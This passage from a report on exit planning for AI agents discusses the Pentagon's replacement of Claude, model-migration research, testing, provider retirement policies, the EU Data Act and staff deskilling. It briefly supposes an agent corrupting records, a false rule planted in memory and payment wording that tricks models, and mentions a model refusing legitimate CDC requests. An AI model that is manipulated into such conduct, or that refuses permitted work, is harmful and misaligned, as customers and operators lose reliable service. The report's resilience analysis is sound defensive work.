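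Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, supported the Pentagon's version, saying that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 13 October 2026). Sankar knows the system well, but his company sells Maven and would hardly want to publicise a disruption. Michael had a similar interest, since the Pentagon was defending the ban in court and he had led its negotiations with Anthropic. A dated list of the systems moved off Claude, checked by someone outside the Pentagon and Palantir, would be much better evidence.

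The 90% figure is also hard to interpret. Michael was talking about classified systems, so the figure doesn't cover contractors' own software. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or work, or how he treated exempt systems. If the remaining tenth contained the hardest cases, the Pentagon could have had much more than a tenth of the work left.

If Michael's account is roughly right, the Pentagon finished much faster than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated. This may be because his estimate was for replacing a whole system, whereas the Pentagon kept Maven and changed only the model inside it. The Pentagon also controls much of its own approval process and could have reviewed the replacements first. A bank can speed up its internal reviews in the same way, but not those of an outside authority.

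There is little evidence on whether the replacements work as well as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. This contradicts the contractors who spoke to Reuters months earlier, although rival models had improved since then. Neither side gave test results. Speed is weak evidence of quality, especially for a model that one contractor had found inconsistent.

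Michael also said the Pentagon was wrong to have been "solely reliant on one model", because any developer might fall behind its rivals. That reason doesn't depend on who was right about Anthropic. The Pentagon now plans to use several, but this will reduce its dependence on each developer only if people can move their work between models. One official told Vincent that staff using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, couldn't build agents or connect a model to their inbox. The official paid for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The platform's limits didn't result from Claude's removal, but they show that a good model helps little if staff can't connect it to their work.

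### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The California court ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August, the day of the original deadline. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor. The removal continued. Michael said in September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk under the second law. Anthropic's challenge under that law was before the federal appeals court in Washington.

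That court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, four days before the final deadline. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The California court had found it undisputed that once the military installed Claude in a national security system, Anthropic could not access it and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. The company couldn't have switched Claude off remotely, though a model can still refuse a request because of its training.

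On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials filed a supporting brief a week later. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court's record made a rehearing likely. A victory for Anthropic could lift the designation, but it wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

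The legal position was uncertain throughout the removal. Breaking Defense pointed out in July that a judge could order agencies and contractors to undo much of the work they were rushing to finish. A bank whose government bans a provider could face the same uncertainty. It would have to start replacing its agent before the courts had ruled, and might want to keep the agent's instructions and records in case the ban was overturned.

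### How hard a test was it?

The Pentagon had a far easier exit than a bank would have if its provider collapsed overnight. The ban was sudden, as in a stressed exit, but the next seven months were closer to a planned one. Anthropic stayed solvent, offered to help and kept providing Claude. The model ran inside the Pentagon's own secure environment, and staff could keep using it while they prepared its replacement.

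DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had lost access to a newer Anthropic model. But most users apparently never had to work without a model.

Suppose Claude had stopped working on 27 February. On 17 March Stanley expected to need more than a month to begin the transition, so it would have started at least seven weeks after Claude stopped. The Pentagon would no doubt have moved faster in an emergency, but until it replaced Claude, analysts would have had to do Claude's work with Excel and other existing tools, during a war and at a volume the military had reached with AI's help. The actual removal provides no evidence that they could have done so.

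The Pentagon was also lucky to have good alternatives. Several developers had models good enough to take over, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the ban. A smaller customer with a specialised agent might not find a supplier so eager. Even a strong general model may need adapting. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found this in 2025 even though it hadn't changed developer. It was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

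The Pentagon also didn't have to deal with an agent that was behaving dangerously. It could leave Claude running for months because officials were prepared to rely on it in combat, whatever they said about the risk. If an agent were corrupting records or blocking innocent customers' cards, the organisation would have to stop it before finding a replacement.

The evidence on delay applies better to harder cases. The Pentagon took about seven months even with a cooperative provider, strong rivals to Claude and the authority to approve its own systems. It spent part of that time writing instructions and asking contractors where they used Claude. A bank could do both at little cost before it needs to leave, rather than while the time allowed by its impact tolerance is running out.

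## Can another model take over the agent's work?

Another model can often take over, but first the organisation has to move or rebuild the other parts of the agent and test the result. Changing the model may take only minutes. An engineer edits the line in the agent's settings that names the model, and the next fraud alert goes to the new one. The other steps take longer, even for organisations that, unlike the Pentagon, don't face recertification.

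### What has to move with the work

| Part of the agent | Can the bank take it? | Work after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes, if it has a copy | Test and adjust the wording |
| Tool definitions | Mostly | Adapt them to the new model and test |
| Memory | Yes, if it can export the notes | Check that the new model can use them |
| Document index | The documents, yes | Rebuild the index if the software that encodes the text changes |
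| Fine-tuned weights | Usually no; they stay with the provider | Train another model on the same examples |
| Test cases | Yes, if it has a copy | Update the expected format of the answers |
| Permissions | No | Issue new credentials and cancel the old ones |
| Approvals | No | Repeat the reviews |

Several of these answers depend on where the bank stores the agent's materials. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for three services that held customers' prompts, test cases and agent designs. It gave almost six months' notice and suggested replacements, but a bank that kept its only test cases there had to copy them elsewhere before it could use them on another model.

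Open standards help most with tools. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 and rival developers later adopted, sets a common format for describing and calling tools. A bank that describes its card-blocking tool this way doesn't have to rebuild the connection for each new model, but it still has to check that the model blocks the right cards.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions of it. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. The bank should keep its training examples, because they are the part it can take to another developer.

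Approvals can lapse even if the bank stays with the same provider. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling agents, would suspend an agent whenever its model version changed and reinstate it only after revalidation. This would stop a bank from relying on an outdated approval, but the bank would need a working fallback during each suspension.

### What a new model makes of old memory

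*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tests how well one model can use another's memory. It uses 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, and the answers are random codes that the models couldn't already know. Two small open-weight models (which anyone can download), Llama and Qwen, each turned the histories into memory. Each then answered questions from its own memory and from the other's.

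Switching models changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a percentage point when the records had fixed fields. Free-form notes were much less reliable. Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes. The differences were mainly due to information the note-writer had left out. In an early check, Llama's notes kept only 64.5% of the evidence needed, compared with 85.6% for Qwen's. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help.

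A bank may therefore discover during a migration that its agent's notes were already incomplete. Working from the notes alone, Goyal and Ray never repaired them well enough for the new model to reach 90% of its normal performance. With the original histories, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never reached it because it ran out of output space each time. Where privacy rules allow, the bank should keep the original case records and test beforehand whether the replacement can rebuild its memory from them. It could also store exceptions in fixed fields, such as the customer, the rule and the expiry date, though Goyal and Ray designed their fields to fit their test and a bank's notes will be messier.

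Document indexes can fail without warning. Goyal and Ray also upgraded the embedding model, which computes the numbers in a vector store. Rebuilding the whole index raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but rebuilding half of it raised accuracy by only 5.0. The old and new lists of numbers were the same length, so the system kept running and showed no error. Building the new index separately and switching when it is complete is safer, and cost only about a cent per history in this test.

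### Why the same instructions can produce different decisions

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models identical instructions and memory and tested them on 96 workplace dilemmas from 12 regulated fields. Deadlines, managers or doubts about a rule often put pressure on the model to break the rule. Across 5,760 runs, including controls, they also challenged the model's first answer. With the shared instructions, Gemma chose a compliant option 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. Gemma's lead was statistically clear over GLM but only barely so over DeepSeek, and DeepSeek and GLM didn't differ measurably.

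Before seeing the dilemmas, all three models had promised strong compliance in every run. A bank therefore can't check a replacement by asking whether it will follow the rules. The added instructions and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no measurable effect on the other two models, so the instructions a bank has developed for its agent may work much less well on another model.

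Research on moving prompts between models gives mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for seven models and tested each prompt unchanged on seven others. Results improved in 31 of the 49 pairings, worsened in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt that helped its own model most made five of the seven other models perform worse. For programming tasks, *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average gain of 3.5 percentage points from a model's own prompt and 1.3 from another model's.

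A replacement model can change many decisions even when average accuracy barely falls. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a test with 400 language questions in which using another model's tuned prompt lowered accuracy by only 1.4% on average but changed almost 10% of the answers. A bank that checked only the average would miss customers whose cards the new agent had started to block.

Whole workflows can also move to another model. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) reports that automatically designed workflows improved three other models' results in 16 of 18 tests. In one of the remaining two, Gemma's mathematics score fell from 58% to 48%, possibly because it couldn't follow so many linked instructions. *OS-Bench* (2026) found that the same model's coding results changed noticeably with the scaffold, the software around the model. A bank that replaces the model and scaffold together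 will find it harder to trace the cause of a new mistake.

Even a newer version of the same model can get cases wrong that the old version got right. Researchers call these "negative flips", and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to predict them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models that judge search results, measured a negative flip rate of 2.3% in an unusually smooth update of Google's Gemini. At that rate, the fraud agent, which handles 4,000 alerts a day, could make up to about 90 new mistakes daily. Returning to the older version sometimes lost more correct answers than upgrading had, so a bank should also test switching back.

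### A company that had to change models

The best real example comes from Verint, a customer-service software company. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven models passed its checks on matters such as privacy, licensing and cost. Two then failed because they couldn't consistently produce the output format the product needed. A third had the same problem until Verint added examples to the prompt. The company rejected three more because it wasn't confident they answered better than the old model, and another because it was too slow.

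Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files. The old prompt transferred surprisingly well. When Casey and colleagues rewrote it for Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with automatic tools, no version was clearly better overall.

This migration was easier than the fraud agent's would be. Verint's system answers questions from supplied documents, mainly for call-centre staff, and doesn't block cards. Verint was also replacing an old, small model with newer ones, so an improvement was likely. Still, the company found a replacement without months of rewriting, which suggests that a well-defined task with a clear test can be moved to another model fairly easily.

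### Replay, shadow running and staged takeover

Engineers usually introduce a replacement in steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting with offline tests, followed by replay, a run in shadow mode, and then live action on a small share of the work. Engineers put the new system into full use only after they have tested the monitoring and the procedure for returning to the old one.

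In replay testing, the bank gives the candidate past alerts and the records that the old agent's tools returned. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a version that compares the two models' observations, inferences and final verdicts without touching any live system. Replay is safe and fast, but the candidate may try to look up a record that the old agent never retrieved. The bank has no saved result for that lookup, and the database may have changed since March.

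Shadow running, a form of the parallel run described earlier, avoids that problem by using today's alerts. The candidate needs permission to read records but not to block cards. *Wactorz* (2026), a system for running agents on local devices, lets operators set the performance measure, the required margin and the minimum number of days before a shadow model may take over. Setting these in advance makes it harder for a team to declare success after a brief period of good results. Shadow running can't show how customers would react to the candidate's decisions, because nobody carries them out.

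A staged takeover, starting with a partial live switch, begins to show this. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited releases with stopping criteria that the organisation sets in advance. The bank might stop if the candidate wrongly blocks more than two cards in a day. It should run the replay and shadow tests before it needs a replacement, and repeat them when either model changes.

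### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the fraud agent handles 4,000 alerts a day and the candidate agrees with it on 97% of them. The two still disagree on 120 alerts a day, which the bank has to examine. If an investigator needs ten minutes for each, the review takes 20 hours a day, or about three full-time staff.

Suppose the bank also wants to be 95% confident that the candidate makes a serious error, such as letting a thief empty an account, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no serious error in *n* independent cases would be 0.999 to the power of *n*. To bring this chance below 5%, the bank needs about 3,000 independent cases without a serious error. A test that allows for one serious error needs about 4,700.

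The agent receives 3,000 alerts in less than a day, but someone has to determine the right answer to each, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes per alert. The cases also have to be independent. If 300 alerts come from one attack on one shop, the bank learns little more from them than from a few, so it should sample across many weeks and kinds of fraud. Even a candidate that passes could make almost four serious errors a day at this volume.

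### Why agreement doesn't prove correctness

If the old agent is right about 95% of alerts, a perfect replacement would agree with it on only 95% of them. That replacement would fail a test that required 97% agreement, while a candidate that copied all of the old agent's mistakes would pass.

Models from different developers share mistakes, so a second opinion from another developer's model is weaker evidence than it appears. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In a much smaller exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models, from two developers, were wrong on six of 46 hard science questions.

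Investigators should check a random sample of the alerts on which both models agree, as well as the disagreements. The bank can also use old cases where it later learned the truth, for example because a customer confirmed the fraud. Automatic grading saves time but needs checking too. Casey and colleagues tried five graders, and even the best accepted an estimated 38% of the wrong answers in Verint's own test set, so they used human judgements to correct for its errors.

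### Alternatives that fail together

A fallback can pass all these tests and still be unavailable or unsafe when the bank needs it.

| Why the bank is leaving | Fallback that may fail too |
|---|---|
| A developer retires the model, or a government bans it | Another company's product that runs on the same model |
| A cloud company has an outage | A rival's model on the same cloud |
| The provider collapses | A rival that all the provider's customers turn to |
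| The agent makes dangerous mistakes | A new model with the same instructions and memory |

Even a routine model retirement can stop every agent that uses the model. Make, which customers use to build automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two retiring Claude models would fail after that date. A bank with one agent built on Make and another from a different software company could lose both at once if both relied on those models. It should ask each vendor which models and cloud companies its product uses.

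Spare capacity is harder to check, as in the earlier example of the ten banks. The bank should at least find out whether its own account with the rival allows 4,000 alerts a day. An account that engineers opened for testing may have a much lower limit.

The last row depends on why the agent went wrong. If someone planted a false rule in its memory, copying that memory will give the replacement the same fault. If criminals have found wording in a payment reference that tricks the model, it may also trick another developer's model. The bank may not know the cause for days. Until it does, a fixed rule or human investigators are safer than another model because they share less with the agent.

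### An open-weight model on standby

A bank that keeps an open-weight model on its own computers can go on using it if the developer retires it or becomes insolvent. The model changes only when the bank changes it, so earlier tests stay useful for longer, although new kinds of fraud will still make them out of date.

Verint's migration is encouraging because Qwen3-32B scored higher than the old Claude model on both test sets and was in the lowest price tier among the finalists. But the migration was a routine replacement of a small model, and Casey and colleagues didn't test Qwen3-32B as an emergency standby for an agent that uses tools. Kang and colleagues' results are also relevant because their three models, all open-weight, behaved differently with the same instructions.

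The bank needs enough computers to run the standby at full volume and engineers who know how to operate it. If the bank plans to rent those computers during the emergency, it again depends on a cloud company having spare capacity. A ban could also cover an open-weight model such as Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

For the fraud agent, a less capable standby model may be enough. It could handle the most urgent alerts while a fixed rule covers the rest and the bank prepares a better replacement. Running the standby on a small share of alerts each day would cost more than storing it unused, but the bank would know that it works.

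### What AI providers now promise

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the minimum notice for retiring a model at 60 days. Requests to the model fail after the retirement date. Retirement announcements in 2025 gave customers between 62 and 189 days, but all five announcements in 2026 that set a date gave 60 to 62. The latest notice period, for Claude Opus 4.5, runs from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 and includes Christmas, when many banks restrict changes to their systems.

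Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for most current models, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. This helps a bank choose a model that will last through its next project. The dates can differ for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, and Anthropic tells cloud customers to check their dates instead of relying on an email.

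OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised versions. Previews may get only two weeks. It may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Its schedule doesn't always seem to match these periods. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. The date can also depend on the product. OpenAI let business customers keep GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT only until 3 April 2026, nine months before the shutdown date for software that calls the model directly.

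Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic guarantees access to a model after retiring it. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity, and Anthropic hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point. Neither retirement policy commits the company to returning customers' data, and neither would keep a model running through a bankruptcy or a ban.

### Does the EU Data Act reach AI services?

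The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers a legal right to switch between "data processing services" (broadly, cloud computing). It doesn't mention AI agents as a category. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that the Act probably covers a model that businesses rent through a programming interface, because they are in effect buying computing power on demand. A consumer chatbot probably falls outside it, because its users are buying answers. Götz (2026), in *SaaS, IaaS & AIaaS*, also treats on-demand AI as a covered service, but notes that lawyers disagree about software that needs heavy customisation.

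The fraud agent's rented model is therefore probably covered. If a supplier built most of the agent specially for the bank, lighter rules apply to that part. Gauci expects the boundary to depend on how the EU's Court of Justice interprets the definition.

The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4 22 gennaio 2026* (2026) explains that the provider of a covered service can require at most two months' notice. It then has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can prove that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer may choose a longer period. From 12 January 2027, the provider can't charge for switching. It may still charge the cost of moving data out if the customer uses two services in parallel, so a shadow run with a rival could incur these fees.

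The law firm Taylor Wessing says that customers can leave without giving a reason and that the contract should list all the data and digital assets they can take. These include the customer's inputs, the service's outputs, and settings the customer has a right to use. For the fraud agent, that probably covers its instructions, logs and stored notes. Gauci finds no way to obtain a model's weights, and the European Commission says the old provider doesn't have to rebuild the service elsewhere. The bank can collect its material under the Act, but it is responsible for getting another model to do the same work.

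The Act suits a planned exit because the notice and switching periods together can take three months. It doesn't stop a developer from retiring a model or ensure that an insolvent developer can help.

Lawmakers may also change the Data Act. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed their negotiating position on a package of digital reforms on 21 October. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the package would amend the Act and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the Council's text would clarify whether providers may charge penalties when customers end fixed-term contracts early. If they may, a bank could pay no switching fee and still owe a large penalty for ending its contract early.

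### Learning from routine retirements

Casey and colleagues report that Verint has to replace a retiring model roughly every 12 months in every product that uses it. A bank can treat each retirement as a small exit and record the dates when it received the notice, found every use of the model, finished testing and moved the last alert. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and access key, which can help them find an old model in a forgotten program.

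These exits are easier than most that a bank should plan for, because the provider is still in business, the old model keeps working during the notice period, and the recommended replacement usually comes from the same developer. The bank could make the practice harder by also testing a rival's model each time, starting from the bank's own copies of the agent's instructions and records. It could then use the measured times to check whether its exit plan is realistic. If moving to the same developer's next model takes fifty days, the bank has little reason to believe a plan that allows ten days for moving to a competitor.

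## Can people take the work back?

People can take back an agent's work if enough of them are available, they still know how to do the work, they can read the records, and they have the tools and authority to act. Planners can easily cover the first condition and assume the other three are met. The evidence on whether people lose their skills is mixed. Even if they keep them, there may be too few people, because an agent can handle far more cases than the team it replaced.

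### What people need before they can start

The bank should count only the people who could start the work tomorrow. The fraud agent runs every day, so keeping 120 people on duty takes 168 who each work five days a week, without allowing for illness or holidays. Most of them will have other jobs by then, so someone has to decide which of those jobs can stop.

People who once did the work may still be unable to take it back. An investigator who moved to the mortgage team two years ago may remember how to read a payment history but not know the past year's fraud patterns. Newer staff may have only worked alongside the agent, so they have no earlier skill to recover.

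The agent's records may also be in a form that only software can use, such as a vector store. Investigators need a plain list of open alerts that shows what the agent has already done about each one. The bank has to save this list regularly somewhere investigators can reach it when the agent is unavailable.

Finally, staff need the access and authority to act without the agent. If the bank has closed the investigators' accounts and retired the screens they used, only the agent can block a card. If a manager must approve every refund above £500, a single manager on duty will soon hold up the whole team.

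People can misjudge how well they would cope without AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without language models for four working days. The participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. Some put work off until the study ended or accepted lower quality. One said she would have refused to take part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, so the study may have missed the most dependent users. The study was small and its participants weren't running a critical service, but their underestimates are a good reason to time staff doing the work rather than ask them how long it would take.

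### An accounting firm that lost its software

The closest real case to a bank losing its fraud agent comes from a Finnish firm with nearly 1,000 employees. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied the firm's accountants who handled clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. Each year the accountants write down the value of these assets, and because accounting and tax rules often give different amounts, someone has to track the difference. From 2008 a specialised program did this and produced tax reports ready to file. In 2015 managers wanted fewer separate systems, so they replaced the program with a general accounting system that couldn't do the same work.

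Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. The accountants had not recorded the differences between the two sets of figures because the old program had always done it, and they hadn't known it needed doing. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that two years of entries were missing. The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's developer to reconstruct the figures.

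A bank could easily miss this sort of failure, because work can continue and reports can look normal, as they did with the accountants. Suppose the fraud agent also reports each confirmed theft to the card network, and nobody has written this down. After the agent is withdrawn, investigators could close every alert on time without reporting any thefts to the network.

The program's reliability had helped cause the problem, because it was so rarely wrong that the accountants stopped checking its results. They also seldom looked at the explanations it could give for its calculations. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping the team's knowledge current, but that person left soon after the program was withdrawn. Managers hadn't enforced training while everything was going well.

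The accountants recovered by studying the tax rules, copying the old program's forms into Excel and working out how it had reached its figures. They could still open the old program's historical records. The firm made outside training compulsory, and the staff wrote manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. A bank whose provider had collapsed might not have the old system to study or the developer's consultants to call.

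This evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the program arrived. At the time of the 2018 paper, only three employees had used both the old and new systems, and one of those had never learned to do the work by hand. The later paper reports that the firm used the program for seven years, while the earlier one reports more than a decade. The program also followed fixed rules and didn't use a language model. But like the fraud agent, it did the whole task, whereas most studies of AI and skill examine tools that only help a person.

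### Did colonoscopists get worse?

The best measurements of skill come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

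*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

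The comparison is observational, so something other than AI may have caused the difference. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, midway through the study. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The later patients may have differed in ways the data didn't capture, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

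Another result suggests that more than skill had changed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without AI in the earlier period. If the doctors had only become dependent on AI, we would expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before without it. The difference could be due to chance, though. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already declined.

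A newer trial found no lasting drop in how often doctors detected a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
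|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance differed measurably before and after using AI. The less experienced doctors improved while using AI but didn't clearly keep the gain afterward. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection rates didn't fall after AI was introduced, although three years of ordinary practice may have hidden some loss of skill.

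The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would help a bank, but its staff would still need to perform well in the first week, and an average over many later examinations could hide a bad start. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. With only 13 doctors, the trial can't rule out a modest loss.

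*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal, which seems about right. In both countries the doctors still held the camera, searched the bowel and decided what to remove, so they kept practising most of the job. Neither study shows what would happen to doctors who had handed over the whole examination for two years.

### What happens when other AI tools disappear

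Studies of other kinds of work have mixed results. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions, and half of them had AI help at first. On the last three questions, after the AI was removed, that half skipped more than the group that had never had it and solved fewer, averaging 76% compared with 89%. People are unlikely to lose reading skills in a single session, so the difference probably reflects effort more than lost ability. A bank could see the same drop on its first day without its agent.

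Beginners who work with AI may not learn skills they would need if it were withdrawn. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They weren't significantly faster. When an organisation loses a coding agent, it needs engineers who can debug the code the agent leaves behind.

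NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes a more encouraging case, in which customer-service staff used an AI assistant that suggested replies. Their productivity rose by 14% on average and by up to 35% among the weakest staff. When the assistant failed unexpectedly, they still did better than before they had it, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions. But they had always chosen which suggestions to use and written to customers themselves, so they had never stopped doing the job.

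The other test came when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Experienced programmers' overall productivity didn't change, though they took slightly longer on simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work during the ban. ChatGPT was only about four months old at the time, so few people could have come to depend on it heavily for their work.

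*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI's effects on human judgement, summarises research by Casner and colleagues on airline automation. Pilots largely kept their ability to fly by hand but became worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. By analogy, a former investigator might still find every screen but be slower to notice that a payment looks odd. A drill made up of routine alerts wouldn't reveal that slowness.

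The evidence is consistent with people staying able to do the parts of a job they still practise. If so, agents that act alone are the biggest concern, because they leave staff with the least practice. Nobody has yet published a good test of whether people can take work back from such an agent after several years.

### Emergencies in which people did take over

Organisations have returned to manual work on a large scale after cyberattacks. On 31 January 2023, ransomware hit ION, whose software many banks and brokers use to process futures trades. The attack affected 42 of ION's clients, according to Insurance Journal (2023). TechRadar's *ION Group ransomware attack affects trading across the world* reports that large customers in the US and Europe had to process trades by hand, with major delays.

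The firms could do this because they still had back-office staff who understood the trades, and because the exchanges were still running and had their own records of each firm's trades. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, also helped by bringing together more than 700 market participants and regulators for updates within a few days. Even so, the US derivatives regulator was still catching up on a key weekly report more than a month later. *Hacked off*, an article on the attack in the trade publication Risk.net, describes a London bank that waited hours for ION to confirm that its system was down. A bank should therefore be able to start its fallback based on what its own staff can see.

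Hospitals prepare for outages more routinely. A typical downtime procedure gives staff paper forms for orders and test results, a recent copy of patients' records that they can read without the main system, and instructions for entering everything once the system returns. Doctors and nurses treat patients themselves even when the system is working, so during an outage they need to change only how they record and communicate their decisions.

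That change is still hard. A cyberattack in October 2020 left the University of Vermont Medical Center without its electronic records for almost a month. Staff worked on paper, but the hospital had to turn away chemotherapy patients because it couldn't open their treatment plans. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 safety incidents linked to record outages. In 46% of them, staff hadn't followed a downtime procedure or the hospital didn't have one. This shows that a hospital can't rely on a procedure its staff have never practised, though it doesn't mean that nearly half of all outages go badly, because incident reports mostly describe things that went wrong.

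In March 2019, ransomware disabled thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay the ransom. Staff worked with pen and paper and switched production lines to manual control, and the BBC reported that some retired workers came back to show colleagues how to run the lines the old way. The company also had backups it could use to rebuild its systems. It still had machines that people could operate and could reach people who knew how to operate them. Even so, output fell sharply in some divisions, and by June the attack had cost about £45 million.

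In all of these cases, computers failed in organisations whose staff had still been doing skilled work the day before. Back-office staff knew what a correct trade looked like, and nurses knew their patients. A bank whose investigators left two years ago would start from a worse position, and would have to hope, as Norsk Hydro did, that it could reach retired staff.

### When a company cuts staff too early

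Commonwealth Bank of Australia nearly lost people it still needed. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It admitted that it hadn't adequately considered all the relevant business factors, and that the 45 jobs weren't redundant. The affected staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

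The bank kept its bot, but the case shows that a large company with detailed call data can misjudge how much work will remain for people, even when the technology works. The bank could correct its mistake cheaply because it noticed within weeks, while the staff were still there. If the bot had failed a year later, the bank would have had to recruit and train replacements while customers waited. A company can protect itself by keeping the old team until the agent has been through a busy season and at least one serious fault.

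### How quickly a backlog grows

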